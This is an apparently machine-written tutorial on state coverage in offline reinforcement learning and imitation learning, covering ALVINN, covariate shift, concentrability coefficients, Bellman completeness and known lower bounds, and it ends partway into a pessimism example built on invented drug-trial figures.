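# State coverage in offline reinforcement learning and imitation from expert demonstrations

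## Learning to act from a fixed set of recordings

Offline reinforcement learning and imitation learning train a system to act, such as an automated driver or a treatment planner, from existing recordings. The system learns without trying anything out, which is often why people choose these methods. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, point to clinical trials, online education and recommendation systems, where people are part of the environment, accurate simulators of people are hard to build, and a half-trained system that experimented on them could do harm. In such settings, logs of normal operation are the natural source of data. State coverage is the degree to which these logs contain the situations that the finished system will meet.

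Driving is the standard example. A skilled driver keeps the car near the middle of the lane, so an hour of recorded driving contains almost nothing about what to do when two wheels are on the verge. Even a learner that copies the recording well will eventually drift a little, and then have to steer from a position it has no example of.

Dean Pomerleau ran into this problem at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s with ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), a small network that steered a converted Chevrolet van. *ALVINN*, his 1988 conference paper, describes training the network on 1,200 computer-generated images of roads seen from many positions and angles. Each image was paired with the steering that would bring the van to the road's centre seven metres ahead. The network then drove a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second. Pomerleau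 hoped to replace the artificial images with real ones taken while a person drove, but he saw that these would lack examples of returning to the centre after a mistake, which the network would also need.

Three years later, Pomerleau published his remedy in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. Software shifted every camera image sideways, in seven steps of 25 centimetres to the left and seven to the right, and adjusted the driver's steering to suit each shifted view. This added positions that the human driver had avoided to the training data. About five minutes of human driving was then enough training, and the van drove itself at up to 20 miles per hour.

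The difficulty persists on newer hardware. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) compares a driving system trained only to imitate recordings with two that also practised in simulators built from driving data. The imitation-only system predicted the human path in held-out recordings slightly better than the other two. But it passed 5 of 24 tests of steering a simulated car back to a good lane position from a small initial offset, while the others each passed all 24.

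In late 2026, *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested leading driving models on ordinary turns. The four models scored on planning from positions that a human driver had reached succeeded on 86–95% of turns. Six models that had to drive the whole turn themselves in simulation passed 36% on average, even under a more lenient rule. Yet several of the systems that failed many turns completed about 90% of straight stretches of equal length, where cars also drift but the models mostly steer them back. Leaving the recorded path evidently does not always cause failure, so Gao and colleagues looked for further causes inside the junction, where a heading error of a few degrees can determine whether the turn succeeds.

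### States, policies and occupancy

A *state*, written $s$, is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. For a car, the state is its position, heading and speed, together with the road and traffic around it. An *action* $a$ is what the learner chooses, such as a steering angle. The *transition* rule $P(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability of each possible next state $s'$, and the *reward* $r(s, a)$ is a number that scores taking action $a$ in state $s$. A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state.

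An episode starts in some state $s_1$. The policy picks an action, the transition rule produces the next state, and the cycle repeats for $H$ steps. $H$ is the *horizon*, and it can be large. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, trained a simulated car that makes 20 decisions per second, so that a one-minute drive has $H = 1{,}200$. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode, and its average under a policy measures how good the policy is:

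$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

Che's *A Tutorial* (2025) uses this fixed-length version. Jiang and Xie instead multiply the reward by another factor of $\gamma < 1$ at each later step. Rewards beyond roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps then count for little, so $1/(1-\gamma)$ serves as the horizon.

The *occupancy distribution* of a policy records how often it visits each pair of state and action:

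$$d^\pi(s,a) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H} \Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t = s,\, a_t = a).$$

Let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be the probability that the system is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at a random step of a random episode under policy $\pi$. The return depends on the policy only through this quantity, since $J(\pi) = H\sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a)$. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the frequency of each state-action pair in the recordings. If an expert policy $\pi_E$ made the recordings, then $\mu$ equals $d^{\pi_E}$ up to sampling error. Assessing coverage means comparing $\mu$ with $d^\pi$ for any policy $\pi$ of interest.

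In practice, a human or artificial driver sees only part of the state. For example, Kieto's system receives camera images and laser measurements from the last quarter of a second. The basic definitions, however, treat what the learner observes as the state.

### One dataset, three things to learn

Each recorded step $(s, a, r, s')$ consists of a state, the action taken there, the reward, and the next state. Different methods use different parts of the step.

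*Behaviour cloning* uses only $s$ and $a$, not the reward. It is supervised learning in which the learner searches for the policy that predicts actions from states with the least difference from the expert's actions, on average over the recorded states. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) distinguishes reinforcement learning, where a human expert may score the system's behaviour, from imitation, where the expert shows how to do the task.

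*Offline reinforcement learning* uses all four entries to search for a policy with a high return. The policy need not resemble the recorded behaviour. If one driver handled the first half of a route well and another handled the second half well, a good method may combine the two halves into a better drive than either recording. This requires evaluating behaviour that nobody recorded from start to finish, commonly with a value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$, the expected sum of rewards after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on.

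A *dynamics model* is learned from $s$, $a$ and $s'$. It predicts the next state from the current state and action, but does not choose actions. A policy can train inside it instead of in the real world. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), this saves a great deal of real interaction but makes the result sensitive to the model's errors and biases. Goff and colleagues trained a dynamics model, which they call a "world model", on up to 400,000 one-minute driving clips. It generates the next camera image from earlier images and the car's movements. When they commanded a sideways shift of half a metre, the generated video shifted by less than that, so a policy trained in such a model learns from consequences slightly different from the real ones.

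### Where the likeness to supervised learning ends

In ordinary supervised learning, test cases resemble training cases because both come from the same source. Take a classifier $h$ that decides whether a photograph contains a cat. Its true error rate is $\mathrm{err}(h)$, and its error rate on $n$ fresh labelled photographs is $\widehat{\mathrm{err}}(h)$. Jiang and Xie call the following standard inequality the foundation of the whole subject. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

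$$\left|\widehat{\mathrm{err}}(h) - \mathrm{err}(h)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2}{\delta}}.$$

A few thousand held-out examples therefore give a reliable estimate of how well the classifier will perform in use. The inequality requires the photographs seen in use to come from the same distribution as the test photographs. This is a fair assumption for many classifiers, since answering "cat" doesn't affect which photograph comes next.

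A steering command affects the states that follow. Behaviour cloning minimises error under the expert's occupancy distribution $d^{\pi_E}$, but the finished policy runs under its own, $d^{\pi}$, and the two differ as soon as the policy does anything the expert would not. This difference between the states in training and those met in use is called *covariate shift*. When early mistakes lead to states where further mistakes are more likely, researchers call the result compounding error. Testing on held-out recordings does not reveal the problem, because those recordings also come from the expert. More recordings of the same kind do not fix it either, because they only give a more precise estimate of the error on the expert's states.

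On held-out moments of recorded routes, the cloned policy's steering was off by about 0.013 on a scale from −1 to 1, but Kieto does not treat this as evidence that the car could drive. When the policy drove on its own, the car went for hours without a collision and recovered from some large deviations. Kieto reports those recoveries as observations, without controlled measurement. The recordings also included some off-centre driving, because each began with a random offset of up to 3 degrees and 25 centimetres sideways. The mismatch between the recorded states and those the policy reaches on its own therefore removes the guarantee of good performance, but a particular policy may still drive well.

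Offline reinforcement learning faces a broader form of the mismatch because it compares many candidate policies, each with its own occupancy distribution, on data from a single distribution $\mu$. Che observes that to rank actions correctly, the learner needs not only small errors in its estimated values but also enough data about the paths that lead to reward and the alternatives at each state.

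*Realizability* is the assumption that the class of functions the learner searches contains the true function to be learned. That function is the expert's policy in behaviour cloning, the transition rule $P$ in learning a dynamics model, and $Q^\pi$ in estimating values. Fitting a straight line to a curved relationship violates realizability, and more data cannot fix this. Realizability does not guarantee coverage, because a class can contain the true function even when the data are not enough to distinguish it from similar functions.

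Reinforcement learning can also fail in a way that supervised learning does not. Jiang and Xie describe a 1996 result of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy in which a standard method for estimating $Q^\pi$ diverges even with infinite data, exact optimisation and a one-parameter function class that contains $Q^\pi$. Each round of the method fits a new estimate to targets computed from the previous one, and those targets may lie outside the class even though $Q^\pi$ is in it.

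### A route with two states

A small example shows what expert recordings leave out. A driver follows a route for $H$ steps. At each step, the driver is in one of two states, *on-route* or *off-route*, and chooses one of two actions, *follow* or *stray*. On-route, follow keeps the driver on the route and stray leads off it. Each step earns a reward of 1 on-route and 0 off-route. The example allows versions with and without an off-route action that leads back. The expert starts on-route and always chooses follow, so never leaves the route.

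"On-route" covers many different bends and junctions. A learner can agree with the expert at nearly all of them and still choose to stray at a few, which is how even a good copy can leave the route.

Every recording then repeats the same step, in which the driver is on-route, chooses follow, receives a reward of 1 and stays on-route. From this one can learn what the expert does on the route, that doing it keeps the driver there, and what reward it brings. No step starts off-route, so the data don't show how the expert gets back, or even that getting back is possible. The action stray never appears either, so the data don't show that straying leads off the route. Thus $\mu(\text{on-route}, \text{follow}) = 1$, and $\mu$ is zero for the other three state-action pairs. Much of the theory counts state-action pairs instead of states alone because a state can be covered, as on-route is here, while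 one of the actions available in it is not.

The lack of off-route data affects policies, value estimates and dynamics models differently. A cloned policy must output some action off-route, but the recordings don't determine which one. A value estimate for the action "stray", or for anything off-route, is a guess. A dynamics model could predict that straying leaves the driver safely on the route, and no recorded step would contradict it. Realizability does not solve these problems, because a class that contains the expert's policy may also contain one that matches the expert everywhere on the route and does the opposite off it. Both policies fit the recordings equally well.

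### Older forms of the same problem

Control engineers encountered the problem of uninformative recordings decades before anyone trained a neural network to drive. In system identification, they build mathematical models of machines and industrial processes from measured inputs and outputs, which is now also called learning a dynamics model. *Numerical Identification of Linear Dynamic Systems from Normal Operating Records* (Åström and Bohlin, 1965) introduced *persistent excitation*, a condition on the input that helps ensure that the estimated parameters approach the true ones as data accumulate. Roughly, the input has to keep varying in enough independent ways that two different models of a given complexity cannot both fit the record. For example, if a driver never turns the wheel, even a long recording of the drive contains no information about how the car responds to steering.

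The "normal operating records" in that title can be poor data for identifying a system. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a control system tends to hold a plant at a set point or on a specific trajectory, and that trajectory may not be rich enough to identify the plant. Good driving limits the data in a similar way. But a linear model has a fixed number of coefficients, so once the input has excited the system in enough directions, the model holds wherever the system stays linear. Driving data from a few junctions gives no similar guarantee for the different junctions elsewhere in a road network.

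In reinforcement learning, the question of state coverage arose from the analysis of errors. Approximate policy iteration alternates between estimating the value of the current policy and switching to the actions that the estimate favours. Known guarantees for it relied on the largest estimation error over all states. Munos (2003), in *Error Bounds for Approximate Policy Iteration*, pointed out that this limited their practical use, because common fitting methods such as linear regression minimise a weighted average of squared errors and may leave a large error in some states. He derived bounds based on such averages. Szepesvári and Munos (2005), in *Finite Time Bounds for Sampling Based Fitted Value Iteration*, wrote that demanding good accuracy over the whole state space was both unrealistic and unnecessary.

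Fitting weights the average error by how often each state-action pair appears in the data, whereas the loss in return depends on the pairs a policy visits. A bound of this type therefore has to include a factor that relates the two distributions. The usual factor is the concentrability coefficient $C$, the largest ratio between how often a policy visits a state-action pair and how often the data contain it.

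## How coverage is measured and how it limits error

The concentrability coefficient compares a policy with the recordings one state-action pair at a time. Comparing whole episodes is a more direct way to use the recordings, but it has drawbacks that lead researchers to measure coverage by state.

### Reweighting whole episodes

Suppose a policy $\pi_D$ made the recordings, and an engineer wants to know the return of a different policy $\pi$ without running it. Researchers call this task *off-policy evaluation*. *Importance sampling* does it by giving more weight to episodes that $\pi$ would have produced more often than $\pi_D$ did, and less weight to the rest. At each step, it divides the probability that $\pi$ gives to the recorded action by the probability that $\pi_D$ gave it. The weight of an episode is the product of these ratios, and the estimate is the average weighted return over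 $n$ episodes:

$$\hat J(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_t^{(i)} \mid s_t^{(i)})}{\pi_D(a_t^{(i)} \mid s_t^{(i)})}\right)\sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t^{(i)}.$$

The transition probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel. The estimate needs neither a value function nor a dynamics model, and it is right on average as long as $\pi_D$ gives some probability to every action that $\pi$ might take.

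An estimate can be right on average and still be far off for any realistic number of episodes. Let $C_{\mathcal A}$ be the largest ratio at any single step. The product of $H$ such ratios can reach $(C_{\mathcal A})^H$, and Jiang and Xie derive the bound

$$|\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim V_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{(C_{\mathcal A})^H}{n}\log\frac{1}{\delta}},$$

where $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant factor, $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. For one-step decisions the exponent is 1, and companies do use the method. With $C_{\mathcal A} = 2$ and 20 steps, the factor is already above a million. It stays moderate over long episodes only if $C_{\mathcal A}$ exceeds 1 by no more than about $1/H$, which restricts the method to policies that hardly differ from $\pi_D$.

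A small example, also from Jiang and Xie, shows this waste. The environment has one state and two actions, both of which lead back to that state. The policy that collected the data chose each action with probability 1/2, while the policy of interest always takes action 1. With $H = 20$, a recorded episode matches the policy of interest only if all 20 of its actions were action 1, which happens about once in a million episodes. A matching episode gets a weight of about a million, and every other episode gets a weight of zero. A thousand recorded episodes will almost certainly include no match, and the estimated return will then be zero, whatever the true return is.

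Yet those thousand recordings contain 20,000 steps, and in about 10,000 of them the recorded policy took action 1. This is plenty to estimate the action's average reward, and the return is 20 times that average. All of the million possible action sequences pass through the same state, and what happens next depends only on the state and the action. Importance sampling doesn't use this fact and treats every history as a separate situation. That helps when the recordings show only part of the state, but otherwise it discards most of the information.

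### The concentrability coefficient

Counting state-action pairs instead of episodes leads to a different ratio. For a policy $\pi$ and recordings with frequencies $\mu$, the concentrability coefficient is

$$C = \max_{s,a}\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)},$$

where $0/0$ counts as 0 and a positive number divided by 0 counts as infinity. The smallest possible value is 1, when the recordings contain every pair exactly as often as the policy visits it. In the coin-toss example, the policy of interest always takes action 1 and the recordings contain it half the time, so $C = 2$ for every horizon. The corresponding factor for importance sampling was $2^{20}$.

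The amount of data needed must grow with $C$. Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024) show this for environments with few states in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. In their argument, the state-action pair with the largest ratio has a reward of either +1 or −1, and all other rewards are zero. If the policy visits this pair often enough to matter, its return can't be estimated without knowing which reward is the true one. Finding out requires at least one recording of the pair, which takes $1/\mu(s,a)$ recorded steps on average. Since $d^\pi(s,a)$ is at most 1, this number is at least $d^\pi(s,a)/\mu(s,a)$, which equals $C$ for this pair.

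### From a density ratio to an error bound

The argument so far shows that evaluation needs a lot of data when coverage is poor. Jiang and Xie derive the converse, that a manageable amount of data is enough when coverage is good, in a longer argument for discounted rewards. Below, $H$ therefore stands for $1/(1-\gamma)$, and $d^\pi$ gives step $t$ a weight proportional to $\gamma^{t-1}$. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no return exceeds $H$.

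Let $f(s,a)$ be any guess at the value function $Q^\pi$. It implies an estimate $J_f(\pi)$ of the return, namely the average of $f$ over starting states and the actions that $\pi$ takes there. The true $Q^\pi$ satisfies a consistency condition, the Bellman equation: the value of a pair equals its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of what follows. Write $\mathcal T^\pi f$ for the right-hand side of this equation with $f$ in place of $Q^\pi$:

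$$(\mathcal T^\pi f)(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb E_{s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s,a),\; a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s')}\left[f(s',a')\right].$$

The *Bellman error* of $f$ at $(s,a)$ is $f(s,a) - (\mathcal T^\pi f)(s,a)$. If $f(s,a) = 10$, the reward is 1, and the discounted value that $f$ assigns to the next step averages 8, the Bellman error is $10 - (1 + 8) = 1$. The Bellman error of $Q^\pi$ is zero everywhere.

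Bellman errors along an episode add up to the error in the return. For a single episode,

$$f(s_1,a_1) - \sum_{t\ge1}\gamma^{t-1}r_t = \sum_{t\ge1}\gamma^{t-1}\left[f(s_t,a_t) - r_t - \gamma f(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\right],$$

because on the right every value of $f$ after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Averaging both sides over the episodes of $\pi$ gives

$$J_f(\pi) - J(\pi) = H\,\mathbb E_{d^\pi}\left[f - \mathcal T^\pi f\right].$$

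The error in the estimated return is exactly $H$ times the average Bellman error over the state-action pairs that $\pi$ visits, so Bellman errors at other pairs have no effect on it.

The learner, however, can only reduce Bellman errors on the recorded pairs. This is where the coefficient comes in. No pair weighs more than $C$ times as much under $d^\pi$ as under $\mu$, so the average of any non-negative quantity is at most $C$ times larger under $d^\pi$. Applying this to the squared Bellman error, and using the fact that an average is never larger in size than the root of the average square, gives

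$$|J_f(\pi) - J(\pi)| \le H\sqrt{C\;\mathbb E_{\mu}\left[(f - \mathcal T^\pi f)^2\right]}.$$

The learner must still find an $f$ with a small squared Bellman error on the recordings. This is difficult because the Bellman error contains an average over possible next states, and a recorded step contains only one of them. If the learner squares the difference between $f(s,a)$ and the observed target (the reward plus the discounted value of the next state), the result is, on average, the squared Bellman error plus the variance of the target. In supervised learning, this variance is the same for every candidate function, so it doesn't affect which one minimises the total. Here it depends on $f$, so minimising the total favours functions whose values vary little between possible next states, even with infinite data. Two independent samples of the reward and next state for the same state-action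 pair would solve this, but they are rarely available outside a simulator.

The standard repair is to estimate the noise and subtract it. For each candidate $f$, the learner fits a second function to the same targets and takes the remaining error as its estimate of the noise. If the learner picks both functions from a class $\mathcal F$, this works only when $\mathcal F$ contains the best possible predictor of the targets, which is $\mathcal T^\pi f$. The assumption that it does, for every $f$ in $\mathcal F$, is *Bellman completeness*:

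$$\mathcal T^\pi f \in \mathcal F \quad\text{for all } f \in \mathcal F.$$

The divergence example of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy violates completeness although it satisfies realizability. Completeness is awkward to assume because adding a single function to the class can destroy it, since the class then has to contain that function's update too. In supervised learning, enlarging the class can only bring it closer to containing the true function. Some environments guarantee completeness. For example, if the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features of the state and action, the linear functions of those features form a complete class. *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Jiang, 2019) also shows that a set of candidate dynamics models that includes the true one is enough to construct a suitable class, so model-based learning has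 an equivalent bound.

Under completeness, the average squared Bellman error of the fitted function $\hat f$ on the recordings is at most of order $H^2\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)/n$, where $n$ now counts recorded steps and $|\mathcal F|$ is the number of candidate functions. Putting the pieces together,

$$|J_{\hat f}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^2\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The error therefore grows as $\sqrt{C/n}$. A policy with four times the coefficient needs four times as many recorded steps for the same accuracy, and halving the error also takes four times as many. The number of states does not appear, and the size of the class enters only through its logarithm, so a million candidates contribute a factor of about 14. The horizon enters as $H^2$ rather than as an exponent. This improvement over importance sampling requires a strong assumption about $\mathcal F$.

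### The route example in numbers

On the two-state route, a perfect expert's recordings contain only the pair (on-route, follow), so the expert's coefficient is 1. For any policy that leaves the route, even once in a thousand episodes, the coefficient is infinite, so the bound gives no information about that policy.

Now let the expert be slightly careless, and use the version of the route in which the action follow leads back from off-route. At each on-route step the expert strays with probability 0.05, and when off-route the expert always returns on the next step. Let $x$ be the long-run share of steps off-route. Departures must balance returns, so $0.05\,(1-x) = x$, which gives $x = 0.05/1.05$, or 4.8%. A policy that spends half its time off-route then has a state ratio of

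$$\frac{0.5}{0.0476} \approx 10.5.$$

One such policy strays whenever it is on the route and returns whenever it is off. Its state-action ratios have the same maximum. The pair (on-route, stray) makes up half of the policy's steps but only 4.8% of the recorded steps, and the same is true of (off-route, follow). So $C \approx 10.5$, and evaluating this policy takes about ten times as much data as evaluating one that behaves like the expert.

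A policy that strays and then stays off-route for good has a state ratio of only about 21, but its coefficient is infinite. The expert never chose to stay off-route, so the recordings contain the off-route state but not the action of staying there. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) therefore requires both the ratio of state frequencies and the ratio of action probabilities within each state to be finite when evaluating a policy in a small environment.

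Counting states instead of whole episodes makes a large difference for the policy that always follows. Its coefficient on the careless expert's data is about 1.1, since 90% of the recorded steps are (on-route, follow). Importance sampling would need episodes in which the expert never strayed, and the chance of such an episode over a one-minute drive of 1,200 steps is $0.95^{1200}$, or about one in $5\times10^{26}$.

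A more skilled expert produces narrower data. If the expert strays with probability 0.01 instead of 0.05, the ratio for the policy that spends half its time off-route rises from 10.5 to about 50, and with probability 0.001 to about 500. Treating "off-route" as a single state also understates how large the ratio can be. If the expert's 4.8% off-route time were spread evenly over a hundred situations (two wheels on the verge, a missed exit, the wrong lane at a junction) and a policy spent half its time in one of them, the ratio would be about 1,050.

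### When the data need only span the right directions

When states are camera images, no two recorded states are identical, and a ratio defined state by state is nearly always infinite. The derivation above suggests a less strict measure. It uses $C$ only to compare the average squared Bellman error under $d^\pi$ with the average under $\mu$, so the measure needs to capture how much these two averages can differ only for functions in $\mathcal F$.

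Suppose $\mathcal F$ consists of linear functions $\phi(s,a)^\top\theta$, where $\phi(s,a)$ is a list of $d$ numerical features and $\theta$ a list of weights. Under completeness, Bellman errors are then linear in the features too. Let $\Sigma_\pi$ and $\Sigma_\mu$ be the averages of $\phi\phi^\top$ under $d^\pi$ and under the recordings. Jiang and Xie show that

$$\max_{u\in\mathbb R^d}\frac{u^\top\Sigma_\pi u}{u^\top\Sigma_\mu u}$$

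can take the place of $C$. Each $u$ is a direction in the space of features. The recordings have to vary in every direction that the policy uses, but they need not contain the policy's actual states. For estimating only the return, an even weaker requirement is enough: the quantity $\bar\phi^\top\Sigma_\mu^{-1}\bar\phi$ has to be small, where $\bar\phi$ is the average feature vector under $\pi$. The recordings then need to cover just one direction.

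For example, a car's only features might be the constant 1 and its sideways offset $x$ from the lane centre, in metres. The recorded offsets are spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, and the policy of interest drives at $x = 0.5$. No recorded state has that offset, so $C$ is infinite. But the average of $x^2$ in the recordings is 0.0033, so the linear measure is $1 + 0.5^2/0.0033$, or about 76. If the recorded offsets were spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, the linear measure would be 4. If the expert always drove exactly at the centre, it would be infinite, because the effect of $x$ can't be estimated from recordings in which $x$ never varies. System identification requires persistent excitation for the same reason.

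The figure of 76 depends on the assumption that the Bellman errors remain linear out to half a metre from the centre. Recordings within ten centimetres of the centre cannot test this. If the tarmac ends at 40 centimetres, the assumption is false and the figure is meaningless.

Feature coverage is also of little use without completeness. Che describes a lower bound for a learner that has only feature coverage and realizability, under which the number of samples must grow at least in proportion to $(d/2)^H$. With $d = 10$ features and $H = 20$ steps, this quantity is about 95 trillion.

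### The price of covering every policy

Evaluating one policy requires coverage of that policy. Offline reinforcement learning usually aims to find the best of many policies, and the obvious procedure is to estimate each candidate's return and pick the highest. This procedure can select a bad policy with poor coverage because its return was overestimated. Its guarantee therefore depends on the largest coefficient among the candidates, and researchers call the requirement that this coefficient be finite and moderate *all-policy coverage*.

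Methods that learn the best policy's value function directly have the same difficulty. Jiang and Xie show that the loss of the policy a method chooses depends on Bellman errors under two occupancy distributions, that policy's own and the best policy's. It is reasonable to expect recordings to contain the best policy's behaviour, since otherwise there is little to learn it from. But nobody knows in advance which policy the method will choose, so the standard analysis assumes coverage of every policy it could choose.

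This is often too strong a requirement. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) gives the example of a single choice between two options, where the recorded policy nearly always took the good one. If it did so 999 times in 1,000, the coefficient is about 1 for the good option and 1,000 for the bad one. Finding a good policy in such data should be easy, yet the guarantee depends on the larger coefficient. Yin and colleagues rank the usual assumptions from strongest to weakest: every reachable state-action pair has positive probability in the data, the data cover all policies, and the data contain every pair that one optimal policy visits. Learning under the weakest assumption requires *pessimism*, which means choosing policies by a lower bound on their value.

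In some environments, the all-policy coverage ratio is very large for every dataset. Chen and Jiang consider a tree in which each of the $|\mathcal A|$ actions leads to a different branch and no branches rejoin. After $H$ steps there are $|\mathcal A|^H$ end points, one for each action sequence. A policy that follows a fixed sequence always reaches the same end point, but any dataset must give some end point at most $1/|\mathcal A|^H$ of its final steps. For the policy that reaches that end point, the ratio of its share to the dataset's is at least $|\mathcal A|^H$, which is over a million for two actions and 20 steps.

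This large ratio reflects a real difficulty. In Chen and Jiang's construction, every end point gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, except one, where the probability is $1/2 + \epsilon$. Finding the exception takes on the order of $|\mathcal A|^H/\epsilon^2$ episodes, even if the learner chooses its own data and its function class satisfies both realizability and completeness. Good coverage thus depends on the environment as well as on how the data is collected.

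Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, turned this observation into a definition. The *coverability* of an environment is the best all-policy coefficient that any dataset could achieve, including one designed with full knowledge of the environment:

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}} = \min_{\mu}\,\max_{\pi}\,\max_{s,a}\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}.$$

Coverability is never larger than the number of state-action pairs, because a dataset with equal shares of every pair achieves that number. For the two-state route, it is therefore at most 4. It can also be far smaller than the number of pairs. In a video game with endless different screen images but only a few hundred hidden positions that determine what happens, coverability depends on the number of positions, not images. Xie and colleagues proved that low coverability, together with completeness, also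 lets a learner that can try things out find a good policy efficiently, without knowing which dataset would have been ideal. An offline learner cannot try things out and has to use the dataset it is given, which may cover far less than the ideal one. A perfect expert's recordings of the route have an infinite all-policy coefficient, even though the route's coverability is at most 4.

### Good coverage and a correct class can still fail

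Every positive result so far has relied on completeness or something similar. Supervised learning needs only realizability, meaning that the function class contains the true function. Chen and Jiang conjectured that realizability is not enough in offline reinforcement learning, even with all-policy coverage, but could not prove it. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved the conjecture in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

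Their proof uses an environment with a single real decision. Action 1 gives a known payoff of 3/8 (ignoring discounting). Action 2 leads at random to one of many intermediate states, and from there chance determines the final state: X pays 1, Y pays 0, and Z pays an amount unknown to the learner. Action 2 can reach only some of the intermediate states, and the learner does not know which. Reachable states lead to X or Y, unreachable ones to Z or Y. There are two possible worlds:

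| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that action 2 can reach | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of X from a reachable state | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of Z from an unreachable state | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Average payoff of action 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Better action | 1 | 2 |
| Recorded transitions from intermediate states to X, Z and Y | 1/8, 3/8, 1/2 | 1/8, 3/8, 1/2 |

The recordings sample all intermediate states equally, whether reachable or not, which makes the final row the same in both worlds. The payoff at Z would distinguish the worlds, since it is 1/3 in world 1 and 1 in world 2, but no policy can reach Z, so the recordings can omit it without losing coverage. The only other way to tell the worlds apart is to find the same intermediate state in several recorded steps, which hardly ever happens when there are enough states.

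Foster and colleagues proved that any algorithm needs a number of samples at least proportional to $S^{1/3}$, where $S$ is the number of states and can be arbitrarily large. In their example, the coefficient is at most 16 for all policies, and the class contains two candidate value functions, one of which is exactly right. But the class is not complete. Each candidate assigns a single value to all intermediate states, while updating the wrong candidate once in world 1 produces 1/4 at the reachable states and 3/4 at the others. A class containing that update would already encode which states are reachable.

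The problem arises because the recordings include extra intermediate states that cannot be reached, which Foster and colleagues call *over-coverage*. If the recordings included only reachable intermediate states, a handful of transitions would reveal the chance of X. The problem also requires randomness. In a deterministic environment, the recorded next state is the only possible one, so the noise disappears and coverage with realizability is sufficient.

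Recordings of unreachable states may seem artificial, so Foster and colleagues gave a second construction in which real policies generate the data. The required number of samples then grows either polynomially with the number of states or exponentially with the coefficient or the horizon. Jia and colleagues point out, however, that the data in this construction still include only the first two steps of each episode. Actual logs contain complete episodes, which could in principle show how states connect.

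Jia and colleagues showed that even with complete episodes, any algorithm for off-policy evaluation can need a number of episodes exponential in $H$. This happens in environments with two actions where a single policy collects the data, the class again has two candidates including the true one, and the coefficient grows no faster than $H^3$.

This happens because the learner has to pool states that its function class cannot tell apart. Suppose the policy being evaluated moves from a state of type A to one of type B, then to type C, where it remains. Type C makes up at least half the recorded states at every step, so the data cover the policy well. But if both candidate functions give A and B equal values, and individual states almost never recur in the data, the learner has to treat A and B as one. Most recorded states in this pool are of type A, and their next state, B, is also in the pool.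 The policy therefore appears to stay in the pool for a long time, while the number of recorded states there falls by about half with every step. Jia and colleagues call the coverage ratio computed on pooled states *aggregated concentrability*. It is exponential in $H$ even though the ordinary coefficient is moderate, and they prove that it determines how much data evaluation requires in the worst case.

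This argument alone would not cover complete episodes, since an episode that visits A, B and C in succession reveals their order. Jia and colleagues therefore inserted many copies of each step into the environment. At every copy, one action leaves the state unchanged and the other replaces it with a fresh draw from the data distribution. The recorded policy chooses between them by coin toss, so by the end of the copies it has almost certainly triggered a fresh draw, and the episode no longer shows which earlier state led to which later one. The result rules out a general guarantee, but it does not show that typical logs are this uninformative, and logs of real systems are unlikely to be scrambled so thoroughly.

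Completeness does not remove every obstacle either when the data cover only the best policy. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, constructed a case with completeness, four candidate value functions and a coefficient of at most 2 for the best policy. Two opening actions differ slightly in reward and lead to different later states, where different final actions are best. The recordings contain only one of these final actions. The learner can narrow the value function down to a few candidates without determining which opening makes the recorded final action correct. To determine this, it must either detect the small difference in reward, which takes many samples, or see the same intermediate state twice, which is rare when there are many such states.

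## Learning when the data cover only some good behaviour

Picking the policy with the highest estimated return is reliable only if the data cover every candidate policy. A pessimistic method picks the policy with the highest lower bound on return, and needs good data about only one good policy.

### Choosing between three drugs

Suppose a clinic has given each of several hundred similar patients one of three drugs, and now wants to choose one for everybody. This is a *bandit* problem, in which every episode starts in the same state and lasts one step. The reward is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. The figures are invented, and the clinic would not know the last column.

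| | Patients | Recovered | Estimated rate | Interval | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug 1 | 60 | 45 | 0.75 | 0.55–0.95 | 0.80 |
| Drug 2 | 6 | 5 | 0.83 | 0.20–1.00 | 0.40 |
| Drug 3 | 600 | 390 | 0.65 | 0.59–0.71 | 0.66 |

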